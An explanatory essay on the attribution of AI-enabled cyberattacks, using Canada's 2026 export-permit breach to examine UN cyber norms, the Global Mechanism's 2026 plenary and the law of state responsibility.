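# Attribution of AI-enabled cyberattacks and the enforcement of norms between states

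## What attribution means and how a norm can bind a state

Attribution is the work of identifying who is behind a cyber operation. It concerns diplomats as well as network defenders because states have agreed at the United Nations on voluntary norms for their behaviour in cyberspace, and many people think nobody can enforce such a norm without knowing who broke it. The government of Canada faced this problem when it announced on 30 November 2026, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), that over several weeks it had found unauthorised activity in its networks. The activity was apparently the work of "malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools", but the government did not say who they were.

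Canada's foreign ministry discovered on 25 November that someone had broken into its online system for export permits, according to ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026). Attackers with AI tools had also hit the European Commission and Britain's pensions department that autumn, though Canada did not link those attacks to its own. On 1 December the government said the breach had affected about 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents. A day later the defence minister, David McGuinty, had no new information about the culprits and suggested that criminals, state actors or hackers could be responsible, according to Bronskill's *Il est difficile d'attribuer un mobile à la cyberattaque du fédéral* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney then told reporters that Canada also has offensive cyber capabilities and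 would use them "if appropriate", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026). The government had not named an attacker to use them against.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. If a foreign intelligence service carried out an intrusion like this, it may have violated a norm. If a criminal gang did it, a norm between states applies at most to the government that sheltered the gang. What a norm can do while the intruder is unidentified depends on what a government has to find out before it can name someone, and on what it would take for a norm to change a state's conduct.

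### Technical, political and legal attribution

People use "attribution" for three different acts. In technical attribution, forensic analysts identify the machines and the group behind an operation by working out where it came from and what methods and infrastructure the attacker used. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame someone. Legal attribution assigns the act to a state under the law of state responsibility, the international law that determines when an act counts as a state's own and what follows if the act was wrongful.

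*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint work of Chinese and European lawyers, points out that a political accusation alone gives the accuser no right to take countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take to get the responsible state to stop or make amends. It must respond to an internationally wrongful act that the law attributes to that state.

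A government can also accuse another state without publishing its evidence. In October 2016 two American agencies jointly announced that the intelligence community was confident the Russian government had hacked the Democratic National Committee. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that they offered no evidence. Canada's official legal position, which Global Affairs Canada set out in 2022 in *International Law applicable in cyberspace*, is that states have no duty to publish the basis of an attribution.

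A government may also know who carried out an attack and stay silent. An official told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that Canada attributes attacks publicly "when it's in our interest to do so". McGuinty's remarks suggest that his government did not know who had broken in, but a government that knew and preferred to keep quiet might have said much the same.

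Even a correct and well-documented accusation might have left Canada without a legal claim. Global Affairs Canada takes the view that cyber espionage does not breach another state's sovereignty, and so does not violate international law. If a foreign service had copied the export files simply to read them, Canada could have named the service and proved the case beyond dispute, but on its own reading of the law it would have had no wrongful act to respond to. It could still have taken unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, but it could not have taken countermeasures.

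### From the machine to the person to the state

Tracing a cyberattack to whoever is responsible takes many steps, and the technical evidence can run out at several of them. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, the security scholar Lin distinguishes three answers to who is responsible: a machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately to blame. In his invented example, someone attacks an American military computer in San Francisco through a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, at a keyboard in Greece, has taken control of Karen's computer. He is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service, the FSB. Two weeks before the attack, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that he was having problems with some activity at a facility in San Francisco,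 but they did not discuss computers.

Karen's machine is the easiest to trace because it connected directly to the victim and left its network address behind. Even so, an investigator can get stuck, because her internet provider may keep the records that match addresses to subscribers for only a short time, or may share one address among many customers. Tracing the attack further back means searching her computer for signs of who controls it, which requires a warrant in Arkansas. If the computer is abroad, investigators need help from the foreign police or, failing that, have to hack it themselves. Every extra relay repeats the problem, and anonymity tools such as Tor, which bounces encrypted traffic around the world, make it worse, so investigators sometimes can't trace the attack any further.

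Even if the trail leads all the way to Greece, a network address in George's name does not show that George was typing. The Canadian authorities were in roughly this position in November 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the country's cyber defence agency, warned in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) that servers running an AI attack tool called ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations for several months. The agency knew about the servers and what software they ran, but it had not attributed the activity to anyone.

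Analysts often attribute intrusions to a threat group, which is more specific than a machine but less specific than a person. A threat group is a set of intrusions that seem to share an operator, and analysts give it a label such as APT28. They group intrusions using two sorts of evidence. Indicators of compromise are technical traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that let others recognise the same attacker. Tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs, are the attacker's usual ways of getting in, moving through a network and taking data. Analysts therefore infer a threat group from similarities between intrusions, and linking it to a government agency is a separate task.

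Identifying the hacker does not establish a state's responsibility either. George could confess everything he knows and might never mention Ivan. On Canada's reading of the law, a state answers for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and a complaint over dinner does not seem to meet that test. Policymakers may want a looser scale, since the analyst Jason Healey argued that "who is to blame?" can matter more to them than "who did it". *From Protest to Power Plant* (2025), a paper on politically motivated hackers, uses Healey's scale, which includes states that merely tolerate hackers, influence them, or support them with resources and guidance.

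Circumstantial clues do little to show whether a state is responsible for an attack. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, gives the hypothetical example of an operation carried out during Moscow business hours, from a Russian address, on a Cyrillic keyboard. The attacker could be any hacker in Russia, with or without the government's support, or a foreigner pretending to be Russian. Evidence planted to make an attack look like another party's work is called a false flag. It can succeed without fooling an intelligence service because, according to another article in The Cipher Brief, the aim is to weaken public confidence in the attribution, and with it the political will to respond.

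But governments need not always take the steps in order. Lin counts as evidence human sources, intercepted communications, history, geopolitics, and monitoring equipment that an agency has already placed on networks an adversary might use. Such equipment reportedly helped the United States trace the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. An agency with a source in Ivan's office might learn that the FSB was involved without ever learning that George exists.

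### Levels of confidence

Because the evidence is rarely complete, intelligence agencies rate their confidence in their judgements as low, moderate or high. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or too fragmentary to support a solid inference. The security company Sophos, which uses a similar scale, reserves moderate confidence for information that is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence. High confidence requires consistent reporting from several sources, few gaps, few assumptions and little sign of deception. Sophos states that even a high-confidence judgement "might be wrong".

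A confidence level describes how good the evidence is, not how likely the conclusion is, so an analyst can have high confidence that an attack was *probably* Russian.

Officials tend to be less careful in public. Rob Joyce, as cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, acknowledged that complete confidence is hard to reach, but said that when the White House accuses someone from the podium, as it did over Sony and NotPetya, "that's 100 percent", according to SC Magazine's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*. He may well be right about those cases, since a government that speaks only when it feels very sure should have a better record than its analysts have overall. The public mostly has to take this on trust. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, published by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that states gave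 a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances.

The law does not require certainty about who is responsible for an attack. Global Affairs Canada says a state taking countermeasures must have "reasonable grounds to believe" it has identified the culprit, a lower standard than a court would apply.

### Four ways a norm can bind

A norm binds a state when it changes what the state does. It is enforceable when others can penalize whoever breaks it. A norm could therefore bind a state even if nobody could enforce it.

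| How the norm binds | Does it need a named attacker? |
|---|---|
| Punishment | Yes, but only the punisher has to know the name |
| Legal liability | Yes, with a partial exception for due diligence |
| Reputation | Yes, in public |
| Restraint that a state has made its own policy | No |

The simplest reason to attribute an attack is to punish whoever is responsible. Lin argues that if nobody can say who that is, nobody can punish them, and deterring the next attack becomes difficult as well. The attribution can stay secret, though. If Carney ordered a covert operation against the intruders, Canada's agencies would need to be sure of their target, but they would not need to convince voters. The threat of punishment may also deter attackers before anyone has identified them, because they can never be fully confident of staying hidden. Lin thinks deterrence in cyberspace is possible only because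 of that risk.

Finlay and Payne's *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* says that state responsibility arises only where the unlawful act is attributable to another state. The act must also breach a binding obligation, so defying a voluntary norm is not enough by itself. Due diligence is a partial exception to the attribution requirement. It is a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harmful operations run from its territory, whoever runs them. In Lin's story, the Americans could ask Greece to shut down the computer knowing only its location, without having heard of George, Sergey or Ivan. However, Canada expects a state to act only once it knows of the activity, only so far as it reasonably can, and only against significant harm to another state's legal rights. A quiet theft of export files might well not trigger the duty.

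Reputation enforces norms through what others think of a state. Global Affairs Canada's *International cyber policy* includes "calling States to account" for activity that runs against the norms. Calling a state to account requires naming it, and the state loses standing only with people who believe the charge. This makes reputation the mechanism most vulnerable to false flags and to evidence that the accuser keeps secret. Suspicion without a formal accusation may also do some damage, but a suspected state can deny everything with few consequences.

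A state that has made restraint its own policy needs no investigator to check its compliance, since it knows what its own agencies have done. The Canadian official whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca said the country's legal statement was partly meant "to set a standard for our own behaviour". Self-interest can also motivate restraint. According to SC Magazine, Kevin Mandia, who ran the security company Mandiant, told an audience that avoiding false flags might be one of the last playground rules that states keep, because none of them wants all the others using false flags too.

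The weakness of self-restraint is that outsiders can hardly see it. A government that leaves hospitals alone may be following a rule, or may have no interest in hospitals. In the Canadian case, if the intruder was a state, its restraint did not keep it out of the export system. A rule of its own may have stopped it from destroying the files it reached, but nobody outside that government could tell.

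### How much of the attack the AI does

An AI-enabled attack is one in which AI does a substantial part of the work. That covers three quite different situations:

- AI assists a person, who runs the intrusion and uses a model for tasks such as writing malicious code or finding weak points.
- AI runs most of the steps under human direction, while a person picks the target, sets the goal and keeps watch.
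- AI runs unattended, and nobody supervises what it does between launch and result.

In late 2026, the most advanced attacks that Canadian authorities described were partly autonomous. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) states, "Cyber attacks are not yet fully autonomous". ARTEX, an agentic offensive framework, links AI agents to hacking tools so that most stages of an intrusion run automatically. A Chinese threat group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used it against hundreds of organisations, and in some cases went from choosing a target to holding privileged access to the target's cloud systems in under three hours. The techniques were old, but the group could now chain them together and repeat them quickly.

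Many attackers can use the same framework. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six threat groups that have used ARTEX. Attackers can also choose which AI model to use. A company that hosts a model can see how its customers use it, but if attackers run an open-weight model themselves, which anyone can download, no company can see how they use it.

Unattended attacks would disrupt the sequence from machine to person to state, because there might be no person at the keyboard to identify. Chen and colleagues warn that automation can obscure the human agency on which state responsibility has traditionally depended. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets out a different sequence of questions for operations that an AI initiates: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Here too, an investigator can answer one question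 but not the next.

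## What the United Nations texts say about blaming a state

Nothing states have agreed at the United Nations obliged Canada to name whoever broke into its export-permit system. Their agreements on attribution are mostly advice to be careful before accusing anyone.

Governments have been negotiating over conduct in cyberspace since 2004, according to *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an analysis from the EU-funded research project EU Cyber Direct. The talks began in six Groups of Governmental Experts, small committees to which a limited number of states each sent an expert. Two Open-Ended Working Groups, which every member state could join, overlapped with the last expert group and then replaced the expert groups. In July 2025 the second working group agreed to set up the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on the security of information and communications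 technologies. The most important wording on attribution comes from the expert groups of 2015 and 2021.

### The eleven norms

Experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, recommended eleven norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The General Assembly then called by consensus on all members to be guided by the report.

| Norm | What a state should do |
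|---|---|
| 13(a) | Work with others on measures that make cyberspace more stable and secure |
| 13(b) | After an incident, weigh all the relevant information, including how hard attribution is |
| 13(c) | Not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| 13(d) | Consider how best to share information and to prosecute criminals and terrorists |
| 13(e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
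| 13(f) | Not deliberately damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or knowingly support those who do |
| 13(g) | Protect its own critical infrastructure |
| 13(h) | Answer appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| 13(i) | Help keep supply chains secure and try to stop malicious tools from spreading |
| 13(j) | Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly |
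| 13(k) | Not harm other states' emergency response teams, or use its own for attacks |

The experts described all these norms as voluntary and non-binding. Only 13(f) and 13(k) list operations that a state should not carry out itself, and anyone alleging a breach of either has to connect the operation to a state. A government can fall short of most of the others without attacking anyone, for example by ignoring a request for help.

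Norm 13(f) is also limited to activity that already violates international law. None of the eleven norms forbids espionage as such. Canada could call its export system critical infrastructure, since each state decides for itself what counts, but copying files does not obviously damage or impair a system. A foreign service that only copied the files may therefore have broken no norm, and on Canada's reading of international law it would have broken no law either.

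### What the 2015 experts wrote about accusations

Norm 13(b), the only norm that mentions attribution, applies to the state responding to an incident, not the one that caused it. The responding state should consider the larger context, "the challenges of attribution" and how serious the consequences are. The experts' list of threats explains why. They thought the speed of attacks, the variety of criminals and terrorists online and the difficulty of tracing an incident all increased risk, and they worried that "destabilizing misperceptions" might lead a government to retaliate against the wrong country.

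The other passage is paragraph 28(f), in the chapter on international law. It begins with the duty of states to meet their obligations for wrongful acts that the law attributes to them. The experts added that an indication that an operation came from a state's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state. They also noted that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated".

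In Lin's story, the rule about territory would protect Greece, because the Americans could not fairly blame its government just because George's keyboard was there. The protection is limited, because the experts wrote only that location "may be" insufficient, so it could sometimes be enough, and investigators can always count it alongside other evidence.

The sentence about accusations is weaker still. In the same passage, the experts wrote that states "must" meet their obligations and "must not" use proxies, but they used "should" for accusers. They also referred only to accusations of wrongful acts, so a government that accuses another of spying, and agrees with Canada that spying is lawful, could argue that the sentence does not apply to it.

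### What the 2021 experts added

Six years later, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), written by experts from 25 states, reviewed each norm. Under its guidance on 13(b), the victim should assess the incident's technical features, its scale and impact and its wider context, and support the assessment with "substantiated facts". Cooperation between national emergency response teams and diplomats can help it support its findings before it reaches a conclusion. Any response should comply with international law, including the rules on settling disputes peacefully.

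The experts also encouraged the victim to consult the state from which the attack seems to have come. This is sensible if the suspect is a state like Greece, whose government may know nothing about George and would probably want to know. If the suspect government ordered the attack, it will presumably deny it, and the consultation will have alerted it to the victim's suspicions. The experts listed the results of such consultations among the things an assessment "can include", so a suspect cannot block an accusation simply by refusing to talk.

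To make these conversations easier, the experts wrote that notifying a state about an attack from its territory does not imply that the state is responsible, and that acknowledging the notice does not mean the state agrees with it.

The 2021 report of the UN Group of Governmental Experts adds very little to paragraph 28(f) of the 2015 report. It repeats that activity originating from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations should be substantiated. It then observes that invoking a state's responsibility involves "complex technical, legal and political considerations". This is true, but it doesn't help an accuser decide whether its evidence is good enough.

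In a different chapter, on building confidence between states, the experts said that making the "evidence base and data supporting decisions" public is important for trust. They presented this as voluntary and did not mention accusations, but it is the closest either group came to recommending that accusers publish their evidence.

The experts also suggested that future UN work could look at how to foster common understandings of attribution and exchanges of practice. The CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva-based organisation that supports victims of cyberattacks, criticised them for never mentioning accountability in connection with state behaviour.

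### Standard of proof, disclosure and a judge

Suppose that on 1 December Canada had named a state, said that it had high confidence and refused to publish any evidence. It is unclear whether this would have met the UN wording, because the experts never specified who has to be satisfied that a charge is substantiated. Canada could argue that it had substantiated the charge to itself and its allies, and that it has no legal duty to do more. The accused state could argue that nobody else can tell whether Canada has secret evidence or is bluffing.

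The United Nations texts say that accusations against a state should be "substantiated", but they do not set a standard of proof. The word could mean reasonable grounds, the test Canada applies to countermeasures, or evidence that would hold up in court. A government with moderate confidence in its finding cannot tell from the texts whether to make the accusation or wait.

No UN body rules on whether a state has violated the norms. The 2015 experts wrote that norms let the international community "assess the activities and intentions of States", but they created no body to do this. The 2021 experts cited the UN Charter's methods for settling serious disputes, which include enquiry, arbitration and going to court. But the Charter lets the parties choose the method, and a state that denies an attack has little reason to choose one that might prove it was responsible.

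### How the Global Mechanism works

The Global Mechanism did not fill this gap. Under the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), it is a forum where only states negotiate and decide. It holds one week of plenary meetings and one week of thematic group meetings a year. One group deals with specific security challenges and the other with building states' capacity. Both are informal and can only send draft recommendations to the plenary. The Mechanism runs in five-year cycles, with a review conference in the fifth year.

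Decisions need consensus, which EU Cyber Direct describes as a de facto veto for every state. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, is slightly more hopeful because multilateral bodies often apply consensus more flexibly than strict unanimity, but it too sees a risk of paralysis. States disagreed even over how to choose the facilitators of the thematic groups. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, designated them, but Nicaragua, Venezuela and others wanted all the members to elect or explicitly approve them, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

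### The July 2026 plenary

The first substantive plenary met in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, and some delegations used it to blame other states directly. On the opening day, the European Union said that Russia's security services were hiring private companies and individuals to support cyberattacks on EU members. The EU and Britain had publicly condemned Russia the week before, and the EU had imposed sanctions, according to the *EU Statement* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

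The EU complained that states keep their distance from the hackers they sponsor so that they can escape responsibility for what the hackers do. Its criticism also covers hackers whom a state merely tolerates, so it is broader than the legal test that Canada describes.

The next morning, Iran's delegate blamed the United States and Israel for cyber operations that accompanied their military strikes, and said that Iran had faced more than 100 cyberattacks a day in February 2026. The delegate also listed "false flag operations and fabricated attribution" among the threats that Iran wanted the forum to address, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The plenary had no procedure for checking Iran's charges or the EU's.

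In June 2025, a ransomware attack locked the medical records of Tonga's entire population and forced its hospitals to go back to using pen and paper. In 2026 Tonga, Australia and New Zealand jointly attributed the attack to an affiliate of a known ransomware group. Tonga's delegate took this as proof that very small states can pursue accountability if they have partners. The case is decent evidence that such states can get help with an investigation, but weaker evidence about norms between states, because the culprit was a criminal group and not a government.

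AI came up repeatedly in the debate on threats. UNIDIR reports that delegations described it as a force multiplier that finds vulnerabilities automatically, speeds up attacks, produces convincing phishing messages and lets less capable attackers take part. The Netherlands warned about AI agents, and separately about states that hide behind proxies. The EU said attackers were using new AI models to exploit previously unknown flaws almost as soon as anyone discovered them.

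These worries are mostly about speed, scale and skill, but they also affect attribution. If a sophisticated operation no longer requires a well-funded agency, investigators can't use its sophistication to rule out other attackers. New Zealand wanted the forum to build a shared understanding of what AI means for cybersecurity and to leave AI governance to other UN processes. That scope would give the forum plenty of room to discuss attribution.

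States remained divided over binding rules. The Russian delegation stressed the need for legally binding agreements, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that took part in the preparatory meetings. Pakistan asked for an international consensus on "regulatory guardrails" for offensive cyber capabilities, as the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's meeting shows. Other states consider the existing framework sufficient and want to focus on putting it into practice.

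A treaty could make more hostile operations unlawful, but victims would still have to show which state was responsible. Unless the treaty also created a court or an inspectorate, they would have to show this to the same governments as they do now.

### Who may bring evidence

The states also disagreed about which outside organisations could attend. According to EU Cyber Direct, states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied for accreditation in the first round. Any one state could block an organisation without giving a reason. The chair then consulted the objecting states, but they did not change their minds. Only a consensus decision can override an objection, so in practice the objecting state has to agree.

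More than 30 organisations and experts protested in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), calling the number of objections unprecedented. Objections came from both sides. Estonia, with the support of every EU member, objected to the Russian security company Positive Technologies. The EEAS did give a reason, saying that the company supported Russian operations.

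This matters for attribution because private companies and researchers hold much of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, published a list of the threat groups using ARTEX. Under the current rules, a state can keep a company out of the plenary for tracing an attack to that state. Outside participants who are admitted must keep their contributions "apolitical", which makes it difficult to accuse a government of hacking.

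The damage is limited because a company can publish a report without UN accreditation, and any friendly delegation can read the findings aloud. Outsiders can also send written submissions and meet the chair informally. But when a government presents the evidence, listeners have to trust its choice of what to present. The plenary loses independent experts who could support an accusation in their own name or say that it is wrong.

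### What states have agreed on and what they have avoided

As of 5 December 2026, the thematic groups had not met; their first meetings were due on 7–11 December. Australia and Egypt were to lead the group on security challenges, whose topic was emerging threats to critical infrastructure, with particular attention to new technology. The topic's title did not mention attribution, but Egypt had told the plenary that it wanted the groups to work through realistic cases from every angle, and people discussing such cases will soon ask who was responsible.

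States have made some progress on attribution. Governments that regularly accuse one another have agreed in writing that an attack's apparent origin may not be enough to blame a state, and that accusers should be able to support their claims. They have also set up a global directory of official contacts for the consultations that the 2021 experts recommended. It opened in May 2024, and the UN tests it every six months. A victim can use it to find whom to contact, although nobody can make the other side answer honestly.

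States have done much less with the 2021 suggestion to work towards a common understanding of attribution. The working group's final report of 2025 does not mention attribution. In its chapter on norms, the states revisited 13(c), (f), (g), (h) and (i), but not 13(b). They noted that AI models had made malicious activity easier, but did not discuss what this might mean for identifying the culprit.

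In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), Australia regretted that the report did not include more on the law of state responsibility. Egypt found it "very alarming" that the new forum would have no thematic group on international law.

The subject probably makes so little progress because governments that accuse others on the basis of secret intelligence do not want to promise to publish it, while those that expect to be accused have no reason to help create a body to judge accusations. Under a consensus rule, either side can keep the question off the agenda.

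## The case that norms cannot bind unless attackers are identified

In 2023 Pakistan said that "the proper application of international law" to cyberspace would be impossible until states solved the problem of attribution. Its statement appears in *Attribution*, a collection of national positions from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. If Pakistan is right, the UN's eleven norms have very little force, because the UN has settled almost nothing about attribution.

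Two independent arguments support this view. The first is that a threat deters a state only if the state expects to be identified as the attacker. The second is that an attack is an internationally wrongful act only if it is attributable to a state, so a victim who cannot link the attack to a state has no legal claim.

### Deterrence needs a culprit

*Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the deterrence argument in full. Some states kept ignoring the UN norms after agreeing to them, and CSIS concludes that norms will have an effect only if states suffer consequences for breaking them. A government that wants to impose consequences needs political attribution to convince its leaders, allies and public that it has the right culprit.

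CSIS asks for "sufficient certainty to justify action" rather than proof that would satisfy a court, and most of the twelve questions it suggests for victims have little to do with forensics. They include whose strategic interests the attack served, whether the target points to a government or a criminal, and whether the suspect has done the same thing elsewhere. These questions are sensible, but they tend to point to whoever is usually blamed, and anyone planning a false flag attack could work out the answers in advance.

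Identifying the attacker is also not enough to deter attacks. Banks observes in *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* that some attackers know or strongly suspect that nobody will respond. A victim that identifies them but does nothing deters them no more than one that has no idea who they are. CSIS likewise considers public naming useless without follow-up, and it suspects that the larger attackers may no longer care whether anyone detects them.

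Its preferred model is the Western effort in the 1990s to stop China from selling missiles. Officials raised the subject at every meeting for several years and shared intelligence, such as satellite images, to show who was responsible. This is a good precedent for persistence but a weaker one for attribution, because it is much easier to trace a missile to its seller than an intrusion to the agency behind it.

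The argument also requires less attribution than the claim "norms cannot bind unless attackers are identified" suggests. CSIS treats years of intrusions by the same state as a single campaign, and thinks the victim need not identify the attacker every time. Canada could fail to identify who was behind the export-permit breach and still penalise a state for five others. A threat of penalties can presumably still deter when there is some doubt about attribution, but how much doubt is a question for formal models of deterrence.

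### A wrongful act needs a breach and a state

The legal argument rests on the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments mostly accept them as a statement of customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

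Under article 2, conduct is internationally wrongful when it is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations. According to the commentary in the United Nations edition of the articles, this rule has no exceptions. A victim need not show that the state intended or caused harm unless the particular obligation requires it.

A state, as Milanovic (2020) points out, is an abstract entity that can act only through human beings, so the law needs rules of attribution to determine whose acts count as the state's. Most people's acts do not. If a French dentist hacks a Canadian ministry on her own initiative, the law does not attribute the hack to France.

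Whether a cyberattack breaches a norm can depend on who carried it out. According to Chatham House (2024), the ransomware attack on Costa Rica probably breached the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, assuming a state was behind it. If criminals acted alone, Costa Rica could at most complain that some state with influence over them had failed to stop them.

### State organs and people with official powers

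Article 4 covers state organs, which include anyone who belongs to the state's structure and acts in an official capacity. Chen and colleagues give the US National Security Agency and military cyber commands as examples. A group without official status can also count as an organ if it depends completely on the state and has no autonomy, but few hacking groups are likely to qualify.

When the attacker is a state organ, the victim does not have to prove that anyone gave an order. Under article 7, a state is responsible for the acts of officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in an official capacity. The International Law Commission (2007) illustrates this with the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to the local barracks and shot him. Mexico was held responsible because the officers had acted under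 cover of their official status and used means that status gave them.

The rule partly solves a problem of evidence. In 1898 the Spanish government argued that without it there would usually be "no practical way of proving" whether an agent had acted on orders. Under the rule, a military hacker's act counts as the state's if he switches off a foreign power grid from an official computer, even if his superiors disapprove, but not if he robs a bank online in his spare time.

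Article 5 makes a state responsible for the acts of private people and companies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A security company with a contract for national cyber defence could qualify, and so could an internet provider that the law requires to carry out surveillance. The company must be using its official powers at the time, but the state is still responsible if the company exceeds them. Lawyers have never settled exactly what governmental authority includes. Article 5 probably does not cover hackers whom a state hires for deniability, because the state is unlikely to pass a law empowering them.

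### Instructions, direction or control

Other private hackers usually fall under article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct that broke the law. Instructions need not be detailed. Direction is less explicit than instruction, and Chen and colleagues take it to imply a continuing relationship in which the state guides the hackers without express orders.

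Most of the argument has been about control. The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had supported the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted the court to hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses. It found that heavy subsidies, and even general control over a highly dependent force, were not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

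The court confirmed this test in 2007 in the Bosnian Genocide case, which Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Serbia and Montenegro. A claimant has to show that the state gave instructions for each operation in which violations occurred or had effective control of it. A close relationship with the group in general is not enough. Chen and colleagues explain effective control as control of an operation from start to finish, including the power to make it fail. Their example is a state that secretly hires a software company to plant malicious code in a popular program, oversees the work and makes sure the program reaches its targets.

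In 1999 a different court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, used a looser test in the Tadić case. It asked whether a state had "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state financed or equipped the group and also helped to plan or supervise its operations. The tribunal was deciding whether a war was international, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to apply its test to the separate question of whether a state was responsible for a wrong.

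Some lawyers think overall control would suit hacking better, because sponsors can keep their involvement just below the stricter threshold of effective control. Overall control would probably catch more of these sponsors, but it applies only to organised groups, and a loose collection of hackers who meet online may not qualify. Chen and colleagues also conclude that it has not become law for cyber operations. Brazil, the Netherlands, Norway and Ireland have endorsed effective control. Germany agrees that the state must control the specific operation or set of operations, but does not expect it to know every technical detail.

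The effective control test excludes much of what states might do with hackers. A ministry might pay a company a monthly fee, lend it tools and buy any interesting data it brings back, but if the company picks the targets, the ministry controls no particular operation. A government that tolerates a ransomware gang as long as it leaves domestic businesses alone is even less involved in each attack. According to Chen and colleagues, harbouring hackers, tolerating them, or giving them money or tools does not satisfy article 8. In July 2026 the EU complained that Russia's security services hire private companies to support attacks. That conduct might satisfy article 8, but only if the EU could connect particular orders to particular attacks.

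### Conduct that a state adopts as its own

Under article 11, a state can also become responsible after the event by acknowledging and adopting someone else's conduct. The International Court of Justice found that Iran had done this when its government gave official approval to the militants who had seized the American embassy in Tehran.

The rule should seldom matter in cyberspace, since deniability is one of the main reasons states use private hackers. Chen and colleagues say that approval alone is not enough, and that a government has to accept responsibility clearly and explicitly at the highest level. Ireland reads the rule more broadly, suggesting that support, approval or even acquiescence might show that a state has taken ownership of an attack.

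### A contractor, a hospital and some servers

Suppose a contractor uses his own government's servers to attack a foreign hospital and encrypt its patient records. Suppose also that it would be unlawful for a state to do this. The victim can prove who owns the servers and that the contractor used them, but not that anyone told him to carry out the attack.

On this evidence the victim has a strong suspicion and probably no case against the state for the attack itself. Lending someone equipment is support, and the Nicaragua judgment requires more than support. The servers still count as evidence, and together with other clues they might justify inferring an order. The answer could change completely if the victim learned one more fact:

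| What the victim learns | Is the attack an act of the state? |
|---|---|
| The "contractor" was really an intelligence officer on duty | Yes, even without an order (articles 4 and 7) |
| The law gave him official powers, and he was using them | Yes, even if he exceeded them (articles 5 and 7) |
| An official told him to attack the hospital | Yes (article 8) |
| An official told him only to copy the records, and he encrypted them as well | Unclear; it depends on whether this was incidental to his task (article 8) |
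| The state paid him, lent him the servers and let him choose his targets | No |
| The government later claimed the attack as its own | Yes (article 11) |

Much depends on the man's terms of employment. The missing order doesn't matter if he is an officer on duty, but it may defeat the victim's case if he is a contractor. The law solves the problem Spain described in 1898 only when states use their own staff, so a state with something to hide has an obvious reason to use someone else.

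The victim could still argue that the state broke the law by lending the servers, much as the court held the United States responsible for its own support for the contras. It could also argue that the state failed in its duty of due diligence, but neither claim would make the attack an act of the state.

### Countermeasures against the wrong country

Attribution matters most when the victim wants to retaliate. A countermeasure is lawful only in response to an earlier wrongful act (GCSP, 2024), and only against the state that committed that act. If the victim disables government servers in one country and the attack turns out to have come from another, the victim has broken the law.

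Banks notes that a victim commits a wrongful act if it takes countermeasures against the wrong country, even when its attribution was reasonable. It would then owe reparation, and the innocent country might be entitled to take countermeasures of its own. A false accusation is much less risky if the accuser does not act on it. The Chinese members of Chen and colleagues' team think such an accusation may not be a wrongful act, although it can damage the accuser's credibility.

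The law forbids a victim to use countermeasures as punishment. Banks worries that if a victim waits until it is confident who attacked, its response may look like punishment for an attack that is already over. He may be overstating the problem, since the attacking state still owes reparation after an unlawful attack ends, and the victim can use countermeasures to press for it.

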